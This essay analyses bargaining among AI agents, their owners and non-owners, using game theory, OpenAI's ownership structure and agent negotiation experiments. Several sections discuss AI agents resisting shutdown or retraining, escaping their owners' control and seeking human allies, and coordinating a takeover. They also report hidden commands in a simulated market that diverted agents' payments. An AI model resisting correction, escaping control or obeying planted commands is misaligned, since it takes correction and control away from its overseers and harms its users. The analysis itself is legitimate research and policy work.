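# Human Owners of AI Agents: Whether Ownership Divides the Human Side in Bargaining with AI

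## Who sits on the human side of the table

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or contracts. Agents already write and run software, place orders, answer customers and negotiate prices, often with little supervision. Economists, lawyers and AI safety researchers have therefore begun to ask how humans and AI agents might bargain, first over work and resources and, in more distant scenarios, over who is in charge. Much of this writing treats humanity as a single party. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, for example, model a game between two players, humans and AIs.

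AI agents have owners, however. An owner is a person, firm or state that holds legal title to an AI agent, or shares in the firm that does, and so gains from the agent's success. Non-owners are people with no significant stake in those gains, which today means most people. Owners and non-owners might bargain with AI agents as one party. The owners' stake might instead divide them from non-owners, or it might align the agents with human interests through their owners. Judging between these possibilities requires some bargaining theory and company law.

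### Twelve units

Suppose humans and AI agents can produce 12 units of something valuable if they cooperate, and must agree on how to divide them. Each party's disagreement point is what it gets if they reach no bargain. If both disagreement points are zero, the standard solution, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, gives each party 6 units.

Now suppose humans can get 4 units on their own, while the agents still get nothing without a deal. Humans will refuse any offer below 4, so only the other 8 units are in dispute. Equally patient and skilled bargainers split those 8 evenly, so humans end up with 4 + 4 = 8 and the agents with 4. In general, each party receives its disagreement point plus half of what remains after subtracting both disagreement points from the total.

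The human share rose from 6 to 8 only because humans had a fallback worth 4 units, so it matters where those units come from. They might come from an economy that can still run without agents, or from the ability to switch agents off and start again. The first requires somebody to keep the staff and the skills, and the second requires somebody to press the switch. If the people with the switch own the agents and would lose a lot of money by using it, the threat is weaker. If the human fallback is worth 1 instead of 4, the human share drops from 8 to 6.5, although the agents are no more capable than before.

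A coalition is a set of parties that act together and share what they obtain. The humans in this example are already a coalition, and the arithmetic depends on owners and non-owners pooling their fallback and finding some way to share the 8 units. An owner and its agents could instead act together against non-owners, or agents from several developers could act together against everyone else.

Courts and legislatures today treat AI agents as property or as tools. An agent cannot hold title to money, own shares or sue somebody who breaks a promise to it. Under current law, then, the 4 units that the example gives to "the agents" go to their owner. Legally, the table today has non-owners on one side and owners with their agents on the other.

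### The chain of ownership

Several parties can call themselves the owner of one agent, and they own different things. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to a share of profits, while control rights let the holder decide what a firm or an agent does. A party often has one without the other.

| Link in the chain | Cash-flow rights | Control rights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, which trains and holds the model | Fees from everyone who uses the model | Sets the model's limits, decides on release, can withdraw it |
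| The developer's shareholders | A claim on future profits, and the gain if they sell their shares | Usually votes for the board, sometimes very few that count |
| The operator, a firm or person that runs an agent | What the agent earns or saves, less the fee | Sets the task, hands over tools and accounts, can stop the agent |
| The state | Taxes, and returns on any stake it has bought | Legislation, and the terms on which it buys or funds |

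OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divides control rights very differently from profit rights. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and restructured in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the restructuring left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the operating company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. They all own the same type of stock, so they share profits in proportion to their holdings, but the Foundation alone appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace any of them at any time.

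How much this control means in practice is harder to say, because the two boards consist largely of the same people. Of the eight Foundation directors on OpenAI's list, seven also took seats on the Group's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety and security committee and only observes at the Group; a second director was to join him in that position within a year. Altman himself reportedly took no shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, which gives him a great deal of control and no direct cash-flow rights. (OpenAI's rival Anthropic separates votes from money by other means: one single share lets a trust appoint most of the board and another will carry 50.1% of the votes, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.)

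The Foundation comes closest in this chain to representing non-owners, since its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. Under the 2019 arrangement, investors' profits were capped and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit; the 2025 restructuring removed the cap, as Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* recounts. The change matters most if agents produce enormous wealth, as writers on bargaining tend to imagine. The nonprofit would once have received everything above the cap, and now receives about a quarter of the whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued, in Transformer's summary, that a fair price would have left it with over half the shares. OpenAI's answer is a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which gives the Foundation significant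 additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away little of its wealth. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants that year came to about $41 million, or about 0.025% of the holdings, according to the same article. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the stake took its present form only two months before the year ended and a nonprofit cannot pay grants out of shares it has not sold.

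Microsoft is in the reverse position, with large cash-flow rights and little control. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), its stake fell to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September. The Foundation's 26% dates from October 2025 and has probably shrunk too, because new shares dilute every holder who does not buy more. At the $1.25 trillion valuation of OpenAI's November 2026 funding round, Microsoft's 24% is worth about $300 billion on paper.

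Microsoft also earns from OpenAI by contract. Infobae reports that Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September, nearly 11% of its total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, points out that this is more than Microsoft made in the quarter from Xbox, or from search and advertising. Part of the money pays for cloud computing and part is a share of OpenAI's own revenue, reportedly 20%, which OpenAI owes until 2030 up to a cap. Yet Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI in the October 2025 settlement. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees this as part of a pattern in which the technology giants hold huge but never controlling stakes in AI developers. He suspects that they stop short only because control would raise red flags.

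The wealth of an owner in this position rises and falls with agents it does not control. In early December 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. Microsoft's shares fell more than 3% the next day, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets*. The Nasdaq index also lost about 2% that day, so the OpenAI news explains at most part of Microsoft's fall.

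Each funding round brings in other shareholders. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, as OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing, so they gain from its growth as both shareholders and suppliers. The first $11 billion of the November round came from investors including Coatue Management, T. Rowe Price and a group from the United Arab Emirates, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) lists MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company, among the investors. OpenAI is also working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and retail investors, which would turn some non-owners into very small owners.

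For now, all these shareholders hold a claim on profits that do not exist yet. According to a report in The Information, cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

Operators see their gains sooner. A company that uses an agent for purchasing keeps the savings immediately. In February 2026 OpenAI counted more than 9 million paying business users, and startups, large firms and governments were building on its platform. A company building there decides what its agent is for, within limits that OpenAI sets. Operators typically rent the model but own the accounts, the data and the proceeds, so ownership of a single agent can be split between two firms.

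The state can be involved at any point in this chain. It taxes the developer and the operator, buys agents for its own offices, and can hold shares through a fund. It can also exert control without owning anything. OpenAI, for example, completed its 2025 restructuring only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### Where the line runs

People who write about catastrophic risk from AI often picture humans and AIs as two sides. The best-known of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On this view, the main danger is that a powerful agent may be misaligned and pursue goals its makers did not intend. Once such an agent no longer needs its owner, it has no more reason to spare the owner than to spare anyone else. Owners and non-owners would then share the same terrible disagreement point, and their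 dispute over dividends would matter little by comparison.

The economist Robin Hanson has complained that this picture treats AIs as a hostile out-group. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs the complaint and grants some of it, but argues that some kinds of difference do warrant fear. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argues that Carlsmith left out an important part of Hanson's case, which is that AIs will not necessarily form a natural, unified coalition against humans. Barnett compares AIs to smart people, who could in principle band together and defeat everyone else but don't, because they have diverse interests and do not think of themselves as a group.

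Barnett concludes that analysts should not treat many AIs, or even many copies of one model, as a single actor. He argues that a violent takeover would be hard to organise, since each AI let into the plan might expose it. He also argues that an AI trained to catch deception in other AIs has no strong reason to switch sides, because it need not see itself as "an AI" facing "the humans". He expects future struggles over power to divide along lines other than AIs against humans.

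One reader, also commenting on Carlsmith's essay, replied that Barnett was assuming many robustly aligned AIs. Without that assumption, AIs that never unite could still leave humans in much the same position as AIs that do. A related reply accepts more of Barnett's picture. An AI agent that escaped its owner's control would probably look for human allies, such as a hostile government that wants its help, and the humans opposing it would use AI agents of their own, so there would be humans and AIs on both sides. But the agents still working for their owners might also be misaligned and might not much care which side wins, so the original worry about misaligned AIs would remain.

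The reply is a significant concession on the question of ownership, because if rogue agents can find human allies, humanity is not a single party even in the scenario where it has the strongest reason to be one.

Critics of AI companies start from that lack of unity and see owners as a faction that will side with its agents. Their best argument is the legal point about the 4 units, that owners collect whatever their agents win from the public. A human front also resembles a cartel, whose members do well as long as none of them deals separately with the other side. The member with the most to gain from a separate deal tends to leave first, and an owner fits that description. The argument's weakness is that it treats owners as a bloc, when OpenAI's owners are a charity, a software company that competes with it for customers, chip and cloud suppliers, a Gulf state's investors and the staff.

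AI developers tend to say that ownership keeps agents on the human side. OpenAI presents its share structure as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth", with a charity in line to become the largest long-term beneficiary. The more general argument is that every agent has an owner who can stop it and may have to pay for the damage it does, and that the owner's gains stay in human hands, where governments can tax them. Hanson similarly expects AIs to grow into roughly human-shaped roles and to obey the same legal and social incentives as people. Carlsmith objects that Hanson too readily assumes these incentives will still bind AIs that have most of the hard power. The same objection applies to ownership, which is also a legal incentive and restrains an agent only while somebody can enforce it.

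Four questions help to tell these views apart in any particular case. The first is who gains from the agents, which depends on cash-flow rights, including contracts like Microsoft's that a list of shareholders would not show. The second is who controls the agents, both on paper and in practice. The third is who bears the harm when an agent does damage, because an owner who pays for it has a reason to restrain the agent that is missing when the harm falls only on strangers. The fourth is what the owners actually did. Their stakes suggest how they will behave, but people sometimes act against their own financial interests.

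## A two-player model of humans and AIs, and what an owner changes

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, present what they believe is the first formal model of strategic competition between humans and AI agents of roughly human ability. Owners play a large part in their explanation of why the two sides would fight, but the two-player model does not represent owners separately.

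The AI agents in this model have goals that partly conflict with human goals, can anticipate what others will do, and have moderate power. Moderate power means that an agent has some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in an open fight. Humans can switch off a weaker agent, and an agent that could defeat humanity without losses would have little reason to bargain.

### Attack or ignore

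Each player can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or bringing them under total control, and AIs attack by stopping humans from pursuing human goals. The table gives the payoffs under present law, which the article calls the state of nature. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| State of nature | Attack | Ignore |
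|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the AIs attack, the humans get 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore the humans, the humans get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. The humans therefore attack whatever they expect the AIs to do. The AIs face the same payoffs, so they attack too. Each side ends up with 1000 when both could have had 3000, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

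Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. The ranking assumes that a successful attacker takes over resources the other side would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that striking first is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other rankings are possible. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

The ranking is open to question because wars are wasteful and most conflicts end in some kind of deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives an example in which two sides compete for a pot of resources, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of the pot. Each side can expect 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the pot from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40%. He argues that humans and AIs might still miss such a deal because they may disagree about who would win, and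 humans may doubt that AIs will honour the terms once the AIs grow stronger.

In the law review article, the conflict starts with the AI company, which owns all of its agent's time and earnings. Any effort the agent spends on its own goals is therefore a loss to the company. An agent whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with an overlap of 80%, so the company will want to switch it off or retrain it. An agent that expects this has reason to resist. If it does, the police, the courts and perhaps the army will take the company's side. The company gets the benefit of a shutdown, while other people bear most of the risk of retaliation.

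Suppose we change Goldstein's example so that an owner decides for the human side, would keep whatever the humans won, and would suffer none of the destruction. War is then worth 50% of the pot to the owner, compared with 40% to humans who bear their own losses. The agent still accepts anything above 40%, so a deal has to give the human side between 50% and 60%. Without the owner, the range was 40% to 60%, so the room for a deal has halved. The assumption is extreme, but any owner who bears less than its share of the damage narrows the range in the same way.

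### Trade instead of war

An obvious remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Salib and Goldstein model this by letting humans exploit AIs without destroying them. An AI that obeys then gets 1500, more than the 1000 it would get by fighting. Humans get 3500 from exploiting it, more than the 3000 they would get by leaving it alone, so neither side starts a war.

This peace depends heavily on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, the two sides would have only 3999 to share. The AIs would need more than 1000 of it to keep obeying, and the humans would need more than 3000 to prefer exploitation to leaving the AIs alone, so no split could satisfy both. Humans could also withdraw the right as soon as it became burdensome, and the AIs would know this.

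The article proposes letting agents make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies can. A contract makes both sides better off, so both have a reason to keep the system going. The underlying example is an ordinary sale without courts, where a buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying, and a seller by taking the money and not delivering. Both expect this, so no sale happens, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 a sale would have brought. Once a court makes the cheater pay, cheating brings only 2, so both keep the agreement.

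The package includes property rights because a contract is worth little to an agent whose owner can take the proceeds, as owners can today. The owner can also forbid any deal it does not benefit from, threaten to delete the agent for disobeying, and break a promise to share the profits.

Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since a breach might leave no court to enforce it. They could sign small contracts, such as one trading computing power for a vaccine. Each such deal earns each side only 3, but the players can repeat deals and can attack only once. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Trade is then better for a player that expects the other side to keep trading. A player that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, so mutual trust remains necessary. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting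 the rights before agents become dangerous, to show that humans mean to cooperate.

The calculation ignores discounting, the habit of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds before trade wins, but this holds only for very patient players. If each round counts for 99.9% as much as the one before, an endless series of 3s adds up to 3 / 0.001 = 3000, which never reaches 5000. The payoffs are schematic, so this does not refute the argument, but it does make the result depend on how large the gains from trade are relative to the gains from war, and on the patience of whoever decides, who on the human side is initially the owner.

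Trade also requires humans to have something to sell, and for this the article relies on comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because the half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an agent short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers even if it could do the job better itself. If the agent is short of energy, the argument fails, because people need energy to live. In *44*, a podcast episode about the article, Salib agreed with the host, Filan, that wages might also fall below what people can live on.

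The evidence that trade keeps the peace comes from humans. In one randomized experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who got the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is evidence about ownership as well as trade, because a financial stake in the other side's prosperity seems to have made people more supportive of peace. Owners of AI agents have a similar stake that non-owners lack. If the effect carries over, owners may favour accommodation with agents before non-owners see a reason to.

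### Humanity as one player

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they treat humans as one player, following classic models of war that treat each state as one player. They defend treating AIs the same way by arguing that copies of one system that share goals and can coordinate may act as a single decision-maker, and that the first human-level system might draw investment away from any others.

The law unites the human side. A conflict begins when an owner decides what to do with its property, and judges, police and even soldiers back that decision by default. As Salib told Filan, "Law lets Sam Altman's payoffs determine what all humans do to a first approximation."

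In this model, the law commits non-owners, without their agreement, to a conflict that an owner has started. A united front would require their agreement. Salib recognises this danger. He told Filan that wars sometimes begin because a leader's private payoffs differ from the country's, and that one can imagine the same happening between humans and AIs.

Goldstein's analysis leaves out competition among special interests within a state. He says that such causes of war have less to do with the party under attack, and that speculating about the motives of future leaders and interest groups would achieve little. The second reason is fair for groups that do not exist yet, but the largest AI developers already have owners, and OpenAI's case shows that outsiders can work out roughly who they are and how they profit.

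### A third player

This example uses invented numbers and has three parties: an agent A, a company O that might own it, and the non-owners H, treated as one party. O has data centres, and H has workers and customers. The agent can make 8 units with help from either O or H, and 12 with help from both. No party can make anything alone, and O and H can make nothing together without the agent.

Two parties could split the difference, as in the earlier twelve-unit example. With three, each party's position depends on what it could do with either of the others. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, accounts for this. Suppose the parties arrive one at a time. Each party receives the average of what its arrival adds, taken over every possible order. With two parties, this gives the same answer as splitting the difference.

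Suppose at first that nobody owns the agent, so that it can work with whomever it likes.

| Order of arrival | A adds | O adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, O, H | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| A, H, O | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| O, A, H | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| O, H, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| H, A, O | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| H, O, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

In the top row, the agent arrives first and adds nothing, O then makes 8 units possible, and H raises the total to 12. The agent gets more than half of the total because it can make O and H compete with each other.

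If O and H form a front, the agent faces one party instead of two. Neither side can make anything alone, so they split the 12 units evenly. The humans get 6 instead of 5.33 and can share the extra 0.67. But O could instead join with the agent against H. They would have a fallback of 8 and get half of the remaining 4, for a total of 10, compared with 9.33 if they bargain separately. The gain is again 0.67, so even without ownership a human front has to compete with an equally good offer from the agent.

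If O owns the agent, A can act only with O's permission. A and H then make 0 units without O instead of 8, and nothing else changes. H now adds value only when it arrives last. This happens in two of the six orders, and H adds 4 units each time, so its share is 8 / 6 = 1.33. Neither A nor O can make anything without the other, so each gets the same share, 5.33.

Robert Gilles, Guillermo Owen and René van den Brink studied games of this type in *Games with Permission Structures* (1992). In their games, some players need a superior's approval before they can cooperate with anyone, so a coalition without the superior loses whatever the subordinate would have contributed.

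O gains 2.67 from owning the agent, half of it from the agent and half from H. The total for humans rises from 5.33 to 6.67, even though non-owners lose half of what they had.

O and H also no longer gain from forming a front. They would get 6 together, less than the combined 6.67 they get separately, so no division of the 6 would leave both better off. The owner has no reason to merge with its agent either, because the two would get 10 as one party and 10.67 as two.

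So far the agent has kept a share for itself, which requires either legal rights or some practical means of holding out, such as working badly until its demands are met. If the agent has no bargaining power, only O and H bargain. O can make 8 with the agent, and H's participation adds 4, which they split evenly, so O gets 10 and H gets 2. Of the three cases, this is the closest to present law. H does slightly better here than against an agent that bargains for itself, because only one party demands a share in return for letting H take part.

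| | Agent | Owner | Non-owners | Humans, separately | Humans, as a front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agent | 6.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 6 |
| Agent that needs permission | 5.33 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 6.67 | 6 |
| Agent without bargaining power | 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

The case without bargaining power is also the closest to standard economics. Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), used the Shapley value to ask who should own a firm's assets. A machine's owner can keep others from using it, which strengthens the owner's bargaining position and weakens that of everyone who needs the machine. An AI agent that bargains for itself and also has an owner differs from a machine, which doesn't bargain for a share, and from a worker, who does but can't be owned. The example therefore needs the permission rule as well.

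Salib and Goldstein describe an early grant of contract and property rights to agents as a costly signal from humans, who could otherwise keep everything the agents produce. In the table's three-player example, only the owner loses, dropping from 10 to 2.67, while non-owners rise from 2 to 2.67. On these numbers, owners would probably oppose the proposal to grant these rights and non-owners would mildly favour it. Salib and Goldstein do expect that AI companies will not give their obsolete, less aligned systems bank accounts unless the law requires it.

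The owners' best reply concerns investment, Hart and Moore's main concern. If the agent costs O 4 units to build, O will build one that needs its permission, because it would receive 5.33, but not an independent one, which would bring in only 2.67. Non-owners would then be choosing between 1.33 and nothing.

### When a front pays

The result about fronts does not depend on these particular numbers. Let v(AO) be what the agent and the owner can make together, v(AOH) what all three can make, and so on, and we assume that nobody makes anything alone.

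If O and H bargain separately, the agent arrives second behind O in one of the six orders, adding v(AO), and second behind H in another, adding v(AH). It arrives last in two orders and adds v(AOH) − v(OH) each time. Its share is therefore

[v(AO) + v(AH)] / 6 + [v(AOH) − v(OH)] / 3.

Against a front, the agent is one of two parties. Its fallback is zero and the front's is v(OH), so the agent gets

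[v(AOH) − v(OH)] / 2.

The front pays if this is less than the agent's share in separate bargaining. Subtracting the common part and multiplying by six leaves the condition

v(AO) + v(AH) > v(AOH) − v(OH).

The left side is the total the agent can make with each human party separately, and the right side is what it adds when both are together. With an independent agent, the left side is 16 and the right side is 12, so the human parties gain by forming a front. Once the agent needs permission, v(AH) is zero and the left side falls to 8, so they lose by forming one.

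Humans, including the owner, can regain a reason to bargain as a front by becoming less dependent on the agent. With v(AO) at 8 and v(AOH) at 12, a front gets O and H a larger combined share only if they could make more than 4 units without the agent. If they could make exactly 4, they get 8 and the agent gets 4 whether or not they join forces, the same division as in the two-party example with a human fallback of 4. If they could make 6, they would get 8.67 separately and 9 as a front.

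Henrick Horn and Asher Wolinsky found a similar pattern in labour bargaining, in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (1988). Two groups of workers who can replace each other gain from forming one union, because the employer can otherwise turn to whichever group is cheaper. If the employer needs both groups, they may do better in separate unions, since each can stop production by itself. In the three-player example, the agent is in the employer's position. An independent agent can replace O with H, so O and H gain from joining together. Ownership makes O irreplaceable, so O does well alone.

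### Agreeing on control, disagreeing on money

Non-owners might still want the agent to have an owner. In the example, ownership reduces what they receive by 1.33 units, from 2.67 to 1.33 after rounding. They are better off with the owned agent if they expect an independent one to do them more than 1.33 units of harm, through fraud or accidents, for example. Against an agent without bargaining power, the threshold is only 0.67, because they then receive 2.

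O prefers ownership at any level of harm, so owners and non-owners can agree that agents should stay under human control while disagreeing about who gets the proceeds. They can support a law that requires every agent to answer to someone, or pay for better ways to switch agents off, without having to bargain with agents as one party. Their alliance can therefore survive even where bargaining jointly would lose money.

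Unless owners pay them, though, non-owners have a reason to support ownership only if they think independent agents are dangerous enough, which gives owners a motive to exaggerate the danger. Owners could instead pay for support. If O handed H 2 of its 5.33 units, through a tax or a distribution of shares, both would have 3.33, and each would be better off than with an independent agent, even a harmless one.

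### Force, harm and several owners

The three-player example leaves out the use of force, which is Salib and Goldstein's main concern. The permission rule works only while O can stop the agent. An agent that can ignore its owner is independent whatever its legal status, and the shares go back to 6.67, 2.67 and 2.67. Whether owners keep control is an empirical question. If the owner in the example loses it, the owner's share halves, and a front with non-owners is again worth 0.67. An owner who thinks only about money would therefore look for allies after losing control, when it has the least to offer them. If the agent could also seize resources by itself, its fallback would be above zero and its share would be larger still.

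The example leaves out harm to people who are not part of a deal. In the case where the agent has no bargaining power, suppose that O's business does 3 units of damage to H if it goes ahead without H's cooperation. O's fallback is still 8, but H's is −3. Cooperation avoids the damage and makes 12, which is 7 more than the two fallbacks combined. Splitting that gain equally gives O 11.5 and H 0.5. The threat of harm improves O's position even if the harm never happens. If O has to compensate H in full, O's fallback is 5 and H's is 0, so O gets 8.5 and H gets 3.5. The liability rule therefore shifts 3 units from O to H.

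Treating non-owners as one party overstates their bargaining power. They are billions of people, and an owner who can replace one with another has little reason to pay any of them well.

Different companies also own different agents. Suppose two companies each have an identical agent without bargaining power, each company and its agent make 8 units together, and H can add 4 by working with one of these pairs. H now adds 4 units unless it arrives before both companies, which happens in a third of the orders, so it gets 2.67 instead of the 2 it would get with one company. With three companies it gets 3. If the two companies merge or agree not to compete for H's cooperation, H gets 2 again, and the companies share the 0.67 it loses.

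## Experiments in which agents bargain for their owners

The three-player game was based on the assumption that an agent under its owner's control gains as much as it can and passes the gains to its owner. Since 2025 researchers have tested this by having language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, bargain on behalf of real or simulated people. These users are operators in the chain of ownership. Their agents differ in quality, so some of the experiments can show whether one user gains at another's expense.

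### Sixty-nine employees

The experiment closest to a real market is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each of them $100 to spend, and had its model Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Each employee then got a Claude agent with instructions based on the interview. For a week the agents listed goods, made offers and closed deals in the office chat system, and the employees could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

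Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel without telling the participants how the runs differed or which one was real. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. The evidence comparing strong and weak agents therefore comes from the two mixed runs, whose deals nobody carried out.

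Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. In the two mixed runs, Opus and Haiku each sold the same 44 items once, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across all 782 deals in the four runs, after adjusting for differences between items, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each advantage was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at picking which deals to pursue.

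A higher price only moves money from one participant to another. An extra deal can leave both parties better off, unless the Opus agent just made it before a Haiku agent could. This may have happened, because adding Haiku agents does not seem to have reduced the total number of deals. The real run, which was all Opus, had 186 deals, and the other three runs averaged 199. The inference is loose because one of those three was also all Opus.

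Anthropic concluded that the people with weaker agents did not notice the difference. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 17 to 11 split is in the direction one would expect if some people did notice, and in a group of 28, at least 20 would have had to agree for the result to pass the usual statistical test. If the ends of the fairness scale stand for buyer and seller, Haiku buyers who paid too much and Haiku sellers who got too little would also cancel out in the average. But the participants saw the results of all four runs side by side, and an ordinary customer sees only one, so if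 the participants had trouble telling the difference, most customers probably would too.

The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Employees who asked for hard bargaining did not sell significantly more often or pay significantly less, and their higher sale prices mostly reflected higher asking prices. The agents could follow instructions about tone, and one that was asked to talk like an exasperated cowboy did so throughout, but Anthropic controlled the agents' quality. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply chains, also found that the split of the gains depended on which developer's model was bargaining.

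Anthropic made both the strong agents and the weak ones. In a commercial version of this market, it could charge both sides regardless of who got the better deal, and the gap between the agents would give people with weaker ones a reason to pay for better ones. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for a service like this, but the respondents were volunteers from Anthropic, so they are a poor guide to what the public would do.

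### What a weaker agent costs

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both agents had the retail price. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget, which ranged from 20% above retail to 20% below cost.

In the baseline negotiation, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the test, acted as both buyer and seller. When one of three weaker models replaced it as seller, the buyer paid 7% to 14% less. When a weaker model replaced it as buyer, the buyer paid 1% to 2% more. Within one family of models, larger versions got better deals in both roles.

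These percentages understate the sellers' losses because they measure the change in price rather than profit. If an item costs the seller $80 and a strong agent sells it for $94, a price 14% lower is about $81, which reduces the profit from $14 to about $1. The averages may not be typical, because they cover only the 39 cases in which every pairing of models reached a deal. The average payment was also above $1.4 million, so the houses probably dominate the averages.

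Zhu, Sun and colleagues worry about consumers who bargain through a small model on their own device against a merchant with a large one. Even a 2% loss on each purchase adds up. Their results suggest that someone selling a car or a house through a cheap agent has more to lose, since the choice of model affected sellers far more than buyers.

Agents also lost money for their users when they weren't facing a stronger opponent. One of the small models, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Buyers' agents bargained less when they had more to spend, and their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked and then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

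Dishonest sellers can exploit a weak agent further. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which agents for invented customers searched for restaurants and contractors, asked questions and paid. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to the customer's agent. These tactics hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two smaller models were vulnerable, and the hidden commands often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business.

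The stronger models had their own flaw, a tendency to take the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, the first business to reply won 60% to 100% of the sales, while the third usually won almost none. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a business gains more from a faster agent than from a better product, and both the customer and the slower business lose. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not to any conflict between the agents' goals and those of their users.

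An experiment with human players suggests the opposite. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. Every player in a group could use the same AI, which suggested moves in one game, commented on the player's own proposals in another, and traded by itself in a third.

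Groups with AI did significantly better than groups without it only when the AI could trade by itself. Players who traded with the AI but did not use it gained too, earning 21.6% more. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than human proposals did, but players who had the final say often changed or ignored the AI's. Still, 44% of participants preferred the version that gave suggestions, and only 19% preferred the one that traded for them.

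The results differ mainly because the experiments used different games. When two agents haggle over one price, a dollar more for one side is a dollar less for the other. A chip that is worth little to one player and a lot to another gives both a reason to trade, and an agent that finds such trades also helps people who don't have an agent. Real commerce involves both kinds of bargaining. The chip experiment doesn't show what happens to people without access to good agents, because all three players had access to the same one.

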